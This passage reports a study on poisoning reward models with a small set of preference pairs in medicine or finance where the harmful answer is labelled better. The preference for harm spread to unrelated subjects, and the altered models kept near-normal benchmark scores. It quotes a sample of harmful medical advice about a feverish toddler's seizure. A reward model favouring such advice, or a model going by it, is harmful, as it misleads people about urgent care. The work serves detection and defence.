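A pair of medical answers also doesn't show whether its lesson applies to all medicine, to all advice, or only to questions like that one. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested this by training each of two strong public reward models on 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer deliberately labeled as better. In one pair, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer says a doctor should see her that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

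They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight subjects, including law, sport and home repairs. Before this training, the Llama reward model never scored a harmful answer higher. After training on the medical pairs, it did so 87.6 per cent of the time, and after training on the financial pairs, more than 95 per cent. The researchers also trained the language models that the reward models were built from. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer.

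| Model family and training pairs | Language model before | After copying the harmful answers | After DPO | Reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | over 95% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

The reward models changed far more than the language models, but the researchers tested the two kinds differently. For reward models, they checked which answer scored higher, and for language models, which answer had the higher average log-probability per token. A language model can assign harmful text a higher probability without writing any. After DPO, none of 800 answers to open-ended questions was misaligned, while training models to copy the harmful answers made 1.2 to 8 per cent of answers misaligned.

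A benign control gives a clue to how the lesson spread. Puri and Prakash trained the Llama reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one won. It then scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5 per cent of the test pairs, up from zero. They suggest this may be because the harmful answers were also more reassuring. If so, the model had again learned a feature that merely accompanied the winning answers. The control training also cut the average lead of sound advice from 37 points to 3, so a much smaller change in scores would have reversed it.

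A developer might not notice such a change. On RewardBench 2, a standard test, the altered Llama models lost only about 5 points overall and still outscored the unaltered Qwen model. The researchers did not train a policy with the altered reward models, so it is unknown how much of the preference for harm would reach a chatbot's answers. Both reward models came from the same developer, and most results rest on a single training run. Still, judges who share a false belief about one subject could easily supply 1,000 pairs. A developer who collects flags in one subject should therefore test the reward model in others before training a policy with it.
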